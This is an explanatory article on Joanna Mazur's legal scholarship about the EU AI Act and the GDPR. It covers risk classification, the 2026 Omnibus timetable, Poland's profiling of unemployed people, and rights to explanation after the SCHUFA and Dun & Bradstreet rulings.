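# Joanna Mazur on the EU AI Act and data protection law

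## Who is Joanna Mazur, and what do the AI Act and the GDPR require?

Joanna Mazur is a legal scholar at the University of Warsaw who studies how European Union law deals with automated decision-making, in which a computer makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. Much of her recent work concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and how it fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data. She is an assistant professor at the university's Faculty of Management and an analyst at two research centres, the Digital Economy Lab (DELab) and the Centre for Antitrust and Regulatory Studies, according to DELab UW's profile page *Joanna Mazur*.

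Mazur defended her doctoral thesis in 2021. In it, she examined whether the algorithms behind automated decisions could count as public information or official documents under EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, according to *Joanna Mazur*, a biography from the Brussels research group LSTS. The thesis became an open-access book. A grant from Poland's National Science Centre supported her work on automated decisions and discrimination from 2019 to 2022. Since 2025 she has held a second one, on how EU digital law works in practice, with a title that begins "New legal acts, old problems with the application of the law?"

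Mazur wrote about the AI Act both before and after its adoption in 2024. The European Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council changed it considerably. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as large language models, and it gave people no right to complain to an authority or ask for an explanation. Criticism of the draft therefore may not apply to the final law.

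- 2023, on the 2021 proposal: in PTI's *Prawo nie zastąpi zdrowego rozsądku* (2023), a round table of Polish lawyers and IT experts, she worried that a procedural approach and unclear terms would weaken the Act.
- 2024, on the 2021 proposal: Mazur and Włoch (2024), in *Embedding digital economy*, argue that the Act leaves protection to expert bodies and gives citizens no means of enforcing their own rights.
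- 2026, on the adopted law: Mazur, in *What should be the role of DPAs*, reports on research into data protection authorities, the national bodies that enforce the GDPR, and their place in enforcing the AI Act.
- July 2026, on the adopted law: Mazur, in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, takes up the same authorities' part in supervising general-purpose AI.

Several of Mazur's other works approach the same problems through automated decisions or data protection. In *Can the Automated State Be Trusted?* (2024), Mazur and Bernatt study the system that assigns court cases to judges in Poland. Her University of Warsaw staff page also lists a 2024 chapter with Choińska on facial recognition in fighting crime and a 2025 article with Sztandar-Sztanderska on a profiling algorithm in Polish labour market policy.

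### How the AI Act works

The EU chose binding rules for AI, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. EU lawmakers modelled the rules on product-safety law, such as the EU's long-standing rules for lifts and toys. Under this kind of law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and an authority can inspect the product afterwards and take it off the market. Article 1 states that the Act aims to improve the internal market and increase the uptake of AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

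The strictness of the Act's requirements depends mainly on a system's purpose. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that practices Article 5 does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR or another law.

High-risk AI systems may go on sale, but only under detailed duties. There are two routes into this class:

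- Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product already under EU product law, or is itself such a product, if that law requires an outside body to check the product. Software in a medical device is a common case.
- Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III of the Act, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

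Article 6(3) provides an exception to the second route. A system is not high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must write down that assessment and register the system. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

The transparency duties of Article 50 form a lower tier. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act barely regulates most other software, such as spam filters, which is subject only to a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened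 that duty. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

General-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the Act because they have no single use by which to classify them. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model and assess its risks, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission alone enforces this chapter, through its AI Office, while national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

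### Who carries the high-risk duties

The Act divides obligations between providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a bank, an employer or a public office, uses it. Providers have most of the obligations because Article 16 makes them responsible for the system's compliance with all the technical requirements, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. Deployers have a shorter list in Article 26.

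| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life | Monitors the system in use and reports risks |
| Data quality (Art. 10) | Uses relevant, representative data and checks them for bias | Ensures that input data are relevant and representative, so far as it controls them |
| Documentation (Art. 11) | Writes the technical file that shows compliance | None |
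| Logging (Art. 12) | Builds the system so that it records events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Instructions (Art. 13) | Explains capabilities, limits and correct use | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
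| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Achieves and declares suitable levels | None |

Deployers must give the people in charge of oversight "the necessary competence, training and authority", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), so a clerk who may not depart from the computer's result would not meet the requirement. The rule on input data binds a deployer only to the extent that the deployer controls those data, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* shows.

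The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, and outside assessors are involved only for biometric systems. A deployer can become a provider, with all the provider's duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it (Article 27). These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

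### How the GDPR works

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers the use of personal data, whatever the technology. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a 2026 slide deck by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, describes the AI Act as a product-safety regulation and the GDPR as a fundamental-rights regulation. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The controller needs a legal basis for each use, must keep to the stated purpose and must collect no more data than it needs. It must also keep records, secure the data and report breaches within 72 hours, duties which Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) summarises. The people whose data it uses have rights against it, including the rights to have their data corrected or erased and to object to its use. They can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

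Three articles matter most for automated decisions:

- Article 15 lets people find out what data a controller holds about them and, where it makes automated decisions, obtain meaningful information about the logic involved.
- Article 22 in principle forbids leaving a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person entirely to a computer.
- Article 35 requires a controller to write an impact assessment before it uses data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

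In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition rather than a right that each person must invoke. Mazur analysed the ruling in *The Judgement of the Court of Justice of the European Union*.

A loan application shows how the two laws apply differently. Suppose a software company trains a system on past loans and sells it to a bank, which uses it to turn applicants down. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller of the applicants' data, so it owes them access and the protection of Article 22. The company is also a controller if it chose to train the system on real customers' records. If the bank instead used a fixed table of points that a credit officer wrote by hand, the AI Act probably wouldn't apply, because its definition of AI excludes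 programs that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR would apply exactly as before. Of the two laws, only the AI Act would apply to AI that controls a lift's brakes and handles no personal data.

Where both laws apply, neither replaces the other. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from Articles 4a and 59 of the Act. Article 59 concerns supervised test environments. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted in place of a narrower rule, lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

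The Omnibus also reduces duplicate paperwork by letting a deployer refer to an existing GDPR impact assessment, or copy parts of it, in the assessment that the AI Act requires. Many questions remain, and in June 2026 companies were still waiting for joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) gave the end of the year as a possible date for the final version.

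### The timetable in December 2026

The AI Act was originally going to apply in stages up to August 2027, according to EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems would have begun six days later.

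| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
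| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union legislators explained the delay by saying that the technical standards setting out how providers can comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise providers. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, as Linkomies (2026) reports in *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads*. This was more than three months after the Act's deadline for guidelines.

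If an algorithm refuses someone a loan or a job in December 2026, the duties in the earlier table will not yet bind anyone, and that person will have to rely mostly on the GDPR. Some systems will remain exempt even after the new dates. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Much of Mazur's research concerns systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

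## Does sorting AI by risk catch the systems that matter?

The AI Act attaches duties mainly to uses that lawmakers already consider dangerous. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law*, published more than a year before the Commission's draft of the Act, Mazur (2019) started instead from automated decisions whose harm nobody can yet estimate. She looked for an answer in environmental law.

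### The precautionary argument

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established how likely or how large it is. It entered the EU treaties in 1992 as a rule for environmental policy, and the EU Court of Justice later applied it to public health. Mazur's argument for extending it to automated decisions runs as follows:

1. Automated decisions can be hard to predict, especially when a program learns from data. The results may depart from what its makers intended, and the makers may not understand why.
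2. The harm can reach whole groups and societies, not only the person who gets the decision.
3. The GDPR does not fully address either problem. It concentrates on individuals, and Article 22 still permits automated decisions based on consent, a contract or a specific law, however unpredictable the results.
4. Environmental law deals with projects that have the same two features. The GDPR already contains two of its tools, impact assessments and rights to information.
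5. The precautionary principle may therefore be worth borrowing too.

Mazur thinks it would go too far to protect the "digital environment" in its own right, as the law protects rivers or wildlife. She relies instead on the link to public health, and her example is RiskER, a system that predicts who will need hospital treatment. She asks whether the threat really differs from that of a harmful substance if criteria such as ethnicity or gender make its predictions less accurate. On this reasoning, the principle would not directly cover credit scoring or hiring.

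Her second proposal goes further and draws on the Commission's 2000 guidance, which divides precaution into four steps: assess the risk and the gaps in the evidence, decide politically whether the risk is acceptable, compare the consequences of acting and not acting in an open and inclusive process, and choose the measures. Mazur finds every step except the open comparison in the GDPR's impact assessment. A controller has to consult the people affected only "where appropriate" and does not have to publish the result. She suggests that expert bodies, working with academics and non-governmental organisations, could take part when a controller consults the data protection authority. They could also consider alternatives to the planned system, as environmental assessments do.

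### Fixed categories and the case for them

In the AI Act, lawmakers assessed risk in advance for whole classes of use. Uncertainty about a system outside those classes does not trigger the high-risk duties. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only under the eight existing headings and only if they pose at least as much risk as a use already listed (Article 7). The Commission therefore needs evidence of the risk, which is missing in the cases that concerned Mazur in 2019.

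She returned to the subject in 2020, while the Commission was still working out its approach, with an article in the law journal *Europejski Przegląd Sądowy* on the proposed regulatory strategies and the building of a digital single market. The DELab UW page *dr Joanna Mazur* also lists a Forbes piece from 18 April 2020, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence the European way, or how not to throw the baby out with the bathwater".

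There is a good case for fixed categories. Kozłowski (2024), in *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji w praktyce*, explains that regulators can't set measurable limits for AI as they can for a chemical, because AI systems adapt and can discriminate for many reasons. Sorting systems by the risk they create is a workable substitute. It also keeps burdens proportionate, since the maker of a spam filter doesn't have to do the paperwork required of a company that scores loan applicants. The European Commission's *Europa na miarę ery cyfrowej* (2021), the press release accompanying the draft, promised more investment and innovation as well as protection for fundamental rights.

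Sorting by risk is also more predictable, because a company can read Annex III before it starts building a system. Under a precautionary test, two national authorities could examine the same system and disagree about whether the uncertainty was serious enough to justify action. In response to the worry about innovation, Mazur argues that precaution need not mean regulation, because a research programme can also be a precautionary measure.

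Kozłowski finds only two clear risk categories in the Act, banned practices and high-risk systems, although EU institutions usually draw a pyramid with four levels. Deepfakes belong to neither category but have their own disclosure duties, and a system subject to those duties may also be high-risk. In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, a paper for the Indian think tank ORF, Yadav also criticises "rigid categorisations", though he thinks the tiered approach could be a model for other countries.

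The Act treats facial recognition, the subject of Mazur's 2024 chapter with Zuzanna Choińska, differently depending on its use. Police may not use it to identify people in public places in real time, apart from some narrow exceptions. Searching recorded footage for a suspect's face is high-risk. Checking that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone, is neither banned nor high-risk.

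### Paperwork, vague terms and bans

At PTI's round table on the draft, Mazur was less worried about where the lines between risk levels fell than about what organisations would do with them. Other speakers had just described how Polish organisations applied the GDPR. Arwid Mednis, a lawyer at the University of Warsaw, thought EU lawmakers had been right to base the GDPR on risk, but that organisations had caught a "fever" of procedures and clauses and cared most about having papers to show an inspector. Wiesław Paluszyński, PTI's president, said that 99% of public bodies only pretended to comply, using ready-made risk maps from law firms that nobody would read. His figure was rhetorical, but nobody at the table disputed the general picture.

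Mazur feared that the same procedural approach would spread to the AI Act, and that terms that are hard to define would weaken the Act further. The adopted law gives some grounds for both fears. The Article 6(3) exception depends on the provider's own written assessment of whether a risk is "significant". A market surveillance authority can reassess the system only after it notices a problem.

Some of the vague terms will become clearer with use. Kozłowski points out that the Act never defines an "AI practice", the term on which all the bans depend. He also notes that the EU Court of Justice has, in consumer cases, interpreted wording similar to the Act's ban on manipulation, so judges will have earlier rulings to draw on.

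Mazur also criticized the Act's bans. She said some of the banned uses should never occur if fundamental rights are protected, so there should be no reason to ban them. This is a fair comment on how well existing law works, but a weaker argument against having the bans, because a specific prohibition means an authority doesn't have to argue each case from general principles. The Act also punishes breaches of the bans with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

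### Two assessments for one system

Mednis, not Mazur, raised the problem of double assessment at the round table. He said that an organisation that uses personal data in an AI system would have to assess the risks under both the GDPR and the AI Act, which would raise its costs. The overlap has since grown, because Article 27 was added to the Act after the draft.

| | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
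|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| When | Before using data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk | Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| What it covers | Whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, the risks and the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs |
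| Role of affected people | Consultation "where appropriate" | No duty to consult |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority |

The two documents overlap most when a single organisation is both controller and deployer. Suppose a bank wants to use a trained model to score loan applicants. Its GDPR assessment will already describe the applicants' data, the risks to them and the safeguards. The 2024 text of Article 27(4) provided that the AI Act assessment should complement the GDPR one, and the Omnibus now lets the bank reuse the earlier document. The bank still has to add whatever is missing, such as who will oversee the model and how applicants can complain. Reusing the document answers much of Mednis's point about cost, but it doesn't address the gap Mazur identified in 2019, because neither article guarantees affected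 people a say.

Article 35 also has a wider reach. It names some cases that always need an assessment, and each national data protection authority must publish a list of others. Mazur presented a survey of these national "black lists" at a DELab UW seminar. Article 35 also sets an open test, so a controller must assess a new and risky use of data even if no list mentions it. Article 27 has no such test and requires no assessment of a use outside Annex III, however risky it is.

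### How Poland profiled unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish labour offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the program with the law behind it. They drew on ministry documents and interviews with twelve people involved in creating the program. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, had obtained some of the documents after a court ruled that the program's formula was public information.

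The program used the answers to 24 questions. Eight, including age, gender and education, came from existing records. A case-worker entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed options. The program gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning worse prospects of a job. It added up the points under two headings, one for how far the person was from finding work and one for how willing they were to take it, multiplied the totals by set coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs. It then recommended a profile:

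- **Profile I:** job placement and, where justified, a few other services.
- **Profile II:** the full range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, with penalties for people who did not cooperate.
- **Profile III:** no right to the regular programmes, and only a few other services, which were hardly available in practice.

Case-workers could choose a different profile if they gave a reason. They did so in fewer than 4% of cases.

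The law required labour offices to match help to each person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had instead adjusted the formula to produce a split decided in advance, with 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect more than a tenth of all unemployed people. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

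The questions also departed from the law. One counted willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for the labour market, although Polish law requires a written contract. Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the power of programmers and statisticians in such projects. In this case, ministry officials and labour-office staff made the main choices, and they had a first version ready more than a year before parliament passed the law. Some of them saw the program as a way around rules on social rights that they disliked but could not change.

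Its statistics were also poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data were unreliable and that the developers had misapplied a psychometric model.

The profiling ended only after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the program could use. The government withdrew the program the following year. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur observe that moving the list of data into an act would have fixed this defect but left the mismatch between the program and the law in place.

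### A worked test: would the AI Act cover the Polish program?

The classification below is a worked example, not a finding by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. It applies today's law to a program that ended before the AI Act existed.

To be covered by the Act, a system must first meet the definition of an AI system. The 2021 proposal covered software that used any technique on a list, which included machine learning, statistical methods and logic-based methods. ZPP (2022), a Polish employers' group, objected that this covered most software. The adopted Article 3(1) has no list and covers a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. Kozłowski considers this definition a clear improvement.

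The Polish program produced recommendations, but it probably did not infer anything in the Act's sense. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, and people wrote these questions, points and cut-offs. The best counter-argument is that a statistician tuned the formula on data from a pilot. But the statistician was working towards a split that the ministry had chosen, and the finished program only did the arithmetic. The program could well have counted as AI under the 2021 definition, so the change that excluded ordinary software probably excluded it too.

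Now suppose the ministry had trained a model on past records to recommend the same three profiles. That would be an AI system, and most likely a high-risk one. Annex III, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, and recital 58 mentions support after the loss of a job. The exception in Article 6(3) would not apply, even though a case-worker made the final choice, because it excludes profiling, and judging someone's job prospects from their personal data is profiling.

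Two programs could therefore use the same questionnaire and deny the same person the same training, but only the one built with machine learning would be subject to the high-risk duties. The GDPR would require an impact assessment for both. For a system like Poland's, the definition of AI matters more than the risk categories, and that definition depends on how a program works rather than what it does to people.

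Even for the trained version, the high-risk duties would solve only part of the problem. As the provider, the ministry would have to check the quality of its data, which might have exposed some of the statistical faults. It would also have to record in the technical file what it had designed the system to optimise, including, if it was honest, the 20–60–20 split. But the file is for the authorities that check compliance, and an unemployed person in profile III would have no right to read it.

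## What can a person affected by an automated decision do?

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave people no right to find out how the AI systems that assessed them worked. Mazur and the sociologist Renata Włoch criticised this in *Embedding digital economy* (*Social & Legal Studies*, online 2023, print 2024). They based their argument on a theory about how societies respond to markets.

### Protection and emancipation

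The economic historian Karl Polanyi described a "double movement" in nineteenth-century industrial societies. Markets spread into areas that custom or the state had governed, and people began to treat labour, land and money as goods for sale. Polanyi called these fictitious commodities because nobody produces them to be sold. Those who suffered from the change demanded protection, and governments responded with factory laws, tariffs and social insurance.

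The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected that protection can also oppress people. A welfare system designed around a male breadwinner, for example, protects his wife from the market but makes her dependent on him. Fraser therefore added a third movement, emancipation, in which people challenge domination wherever it comes from, including from the institutions that protect them.

Mazur and Włoch find no such third movement in the proposal. They argue that it invoked fundamental rights but left their protection to expert bodies, and gave "societal actors" no way to enforce rights concerning AI. In their view, the Act mostly serves to build the EU's political position as the only body able to protect citizens from new technology.

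They were right about the draft's contents. Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* also found that the draft's high-risk rules didn't require anyone to inform affected people, and suggested adding that duty. The claim about the EU's motives is harder to test, because lawmakers who simply copied product-safety law would have written much the same draft. That kind of law relies on inspectors rather than on the people a product might harm.

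### Three additions to the adopted Act

The European Parliament and the Council added three provisions that bear directly on the charge.

Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so a campaign group can complain too. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not require it to decide each case or tell the complainant the result. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a data protection authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaints, and lets them go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

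Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, under these conditions:

- The deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
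- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no exception in EU or national law applies.

The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, notes that the third condition depends on the person's own view, which makes the right broad. She suggests that the "main elements" could follow Polish administrative law, which requires a decision to state its legal basis and its factual and legal reasons.

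The right under Article 86 is still fragile, because it does not apply if the provider correctly concludes under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk. It also entitles people only to an explanation, not to a new decision or human review.

Article 110 brings the AI Act under the EU directive on representative actions. Approved consumer organisations can therefore ask a court to stop a breach of the Act or to order redress, such as compensation. Of the three additions, it comes closest to what Mazur and Włoch wanted, since it lets a group act without waiting for an authority. But it covers only consumers harmed by businesses, so it could help borrowers but generally not job applicants or people profiled by a labour office.

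The criticism that people have no way to enforce their rights is therefore out of date. But someone who wants a high-risk system checked or withdrawn still depends mostly on an authority's willingness to act. Ljungholm (2026) argues in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* that both the AI Act, as adopted, and Article 22 of the GDPR leave structural gaps.

### Does the 2026 delay affect Article 86?

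On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the parts of Chapter III that classify Annex III systems and set out the duties for them, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A deployer could probably refuse a request for an explanation made in December 2026. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the system as high-risk, has been postponed to December 2027. The deployer could also rely on Article 111, which exempts systems already on the market. That exemption will continue after the delay ends, so some people will still have no right to an explanation under the Act in 2028.

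Articles 85 and 110 are usable now, but only against breaches of rules that already apply, such as the bans and the transparency duties.

### A loan refused on a credit score

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €10,000. A credit agency's program gives her a score of 540, and the bank turns her down because it requires 600.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank may leave a decision that significantly affects a customer entirely to a computer only on the basis of a contract, a specific law or the customer's explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

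The agency could deny responsibility on the grounds that it only calculated a number, and the bank on the grounds that an employee made the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the different factors secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would owe one but might not know how the score was calculated.

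In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not understand either. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. The agency in the example could tell the woman that one unpaid phone bill had lowered her score by 70 points and that she would otherwise have scored 610.

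Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In Austrian and Icelandic cases that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, authorities had already ordered companies to reveal the data behind a score, how those data affected it and why a person had received that particular score.

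Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the human involved has real influence over it. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Portuguese university that used software to monitor students during exams. Staff could make the final decision, but the data protection authority did not consider that enough to avoid Article 22. Staff also needed instructions on when to follow the software and when not to.

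| How the bank reaches its decision | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86, once usable |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own AI refuses the loan automatically | Article 22 applies, and the bank must explain the result under Article 15 | Adds little, because the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation |
| A clerk always follows the agency's score | Article 22 applies to the score, and the agency must explain it | The bank may owe an explanation but not know the agency's method |
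| A loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it | Article 22 does not apply; she can see her data and score, but has no guaranteed explanation of the logic | The bank must explain the system's role and the main elements of its decision, if it based the decision on the score |

The AI Act adds most in the third row. Nizioł notes that Article 86 covers partly automated decisions, and she reads it as also protecting companies and applying to decisions made without personal data. The second row is less certain. If the agency runs the AI system and the bank only receives a score, the agency looks like the deployer, although the bank decides on the loan. Nizioł suggests applying the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to Article 86, so that a score with a decisive influence would itself count as the decision.

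National law may also help. Nizioł points to Polish banking law, which already gives people a right to an explanation of the basis for a decision on their creditworthiness.

### Algorithms as public information

An explanation of one refusal may be true without revealing discrimination. Suppose the agency also takes 50 points from everyone in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The woman learns that the phone bill alone would have made the difference, so she has no reason to ask about her postcode. Even if the agency told her about the postcode deduction, she would not know how many of her neighbours had been refused loans for the same reason.

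Mazur (2018), in *Right to Access Information as a Collective-Based Approach*, argued that the GDPR misses this kind of harm because it focuses on individuals. She wanted access to a "model-centric" explanation, which shows the factors a system uses, how much weight each has and how the system turns them into a result. She found Article 80, the GDPR's provision for collective action, inadequate. It allows an organisation to represent people only in using rights that each of them already has, and member states may choose whether to let the organisation act without a mandate from those people.

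Court rulings have since partly addressed two of Mazur's criticisms. She objected that Article 22 ignored decisions based predominantly, but not solely, on automation, but after *SCHUFA* it covers many of them. She also feared that people would get their data without the analysis that led to the result. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, they are entitled to at least an intelligible explanation of that analysis.

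Her alternative starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Since 2006, the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as including, under certain conditions, a right to information that the state holds. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the court set out what matters:

- **Purpose:** the applicant needs the information to contribute to public debate.
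- **Content:** the information is of public interest.
- **Role:** the applicant informs the public, as journalists and non-governmental organisations do.
- **Availability:** the information already exists and is ready to hand over.

Mazur argues that an algorithm used by the state can meet these conditions because it is information about how an authority organises its decisions. A journalist or an organisation with technical expertise could then study the algorithm on behalf of everyone affected. The state could refuse access only if the refusal had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim such as public safety, and was necessary in a democratic society.

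The argument covers only systems used by the state, so it would not help the woman with the bank loan. It also has a weaker basis in EU law. In *Autoreferat rozprawy doktorskiej* (2021), a summary of her thesis, Mazur concludes that an algorithm held by an EU institution could count as an official document. For algorithms used by member states, she found no sufficient basis in the EU Court's cautious case law, which treats access to information as a matter of EU institutions' documents rather than of free expression. She pursued the subject in two 2021 articles, *Can public access to documents support the transparency of automated decision-making?* and *Automated decision-making systems as a challenge for effective legal protection*.

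In the summary, Mazur mainly proposes that states should have to publish the source code of public-sector systems when the code replaces legal rules. In her example, a social assistance statute that openly gave people less because of their sex would breach the ban on discrimination, but a program could apply the same criterion without anyone outside the authority noticing.

Others have tried to use the GDPR itself collectively. In *Collectively exercising the right of access*, researchers studied over a hundred requests citizens had sent for their own data. Many organisations broke the law in their replies, and the participants did not find the requests an effective way to learn how their data was used. The researchers saw more promise in treating the requests as a joint effort. Mahieu and Ausloos (2020), in *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights*, asked the European Commission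 to recognise and support the collective use of access rights. The advantage of this route over Mazur's is that it also reaches private companies, but it depends on enough people taking part and on organisations answering properly.

### Trade secrets and unreadable models

Authorities often buy their software, and the seller may want to keep its workings secret. In her thesis, *Prawo dostępu do informacji dotyczących zautomatyzowanego podejmowania decyzji wobec zakazu dyskryminacji*, Mazur (2020) shows that several kinds of law help the seller do this. Copyright law allows outsiders to reconstruct a program's source code to make other programs work with it, but not to test it for discrimination. Even the authority may not get the code under its licence, especially if it uses the software as an online service.

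Mazur's partial answer to the problem of trade secrecy is Article 1(2)(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public bodies in the public interest. This could help an inspector or a court, but it does not give the public access. An authority can avoid much of the problem by making disclosure a condition of its contract with the company. Mazur (2021), in *The algorithm as public information in European law*, the book based on her thesis, considers both public procurement and partial disclosure. Information about a system can include its rules, parameters, data and documentation as well as its code, so an authority may be able to release some of these and withhold the rest.

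Technical opacity is the more difficult objection, and Mazur acknowledges it. She also cites figures showing that only 44% of Poles had at least basic digital skills in 2019. Specialist organisations could make up for this lack of skills, but they can't find the reasons for a decision in a trained model that its own makers don't understand. The state would not have to write an analysis for them either, because the right covers only information that is "ready and available".

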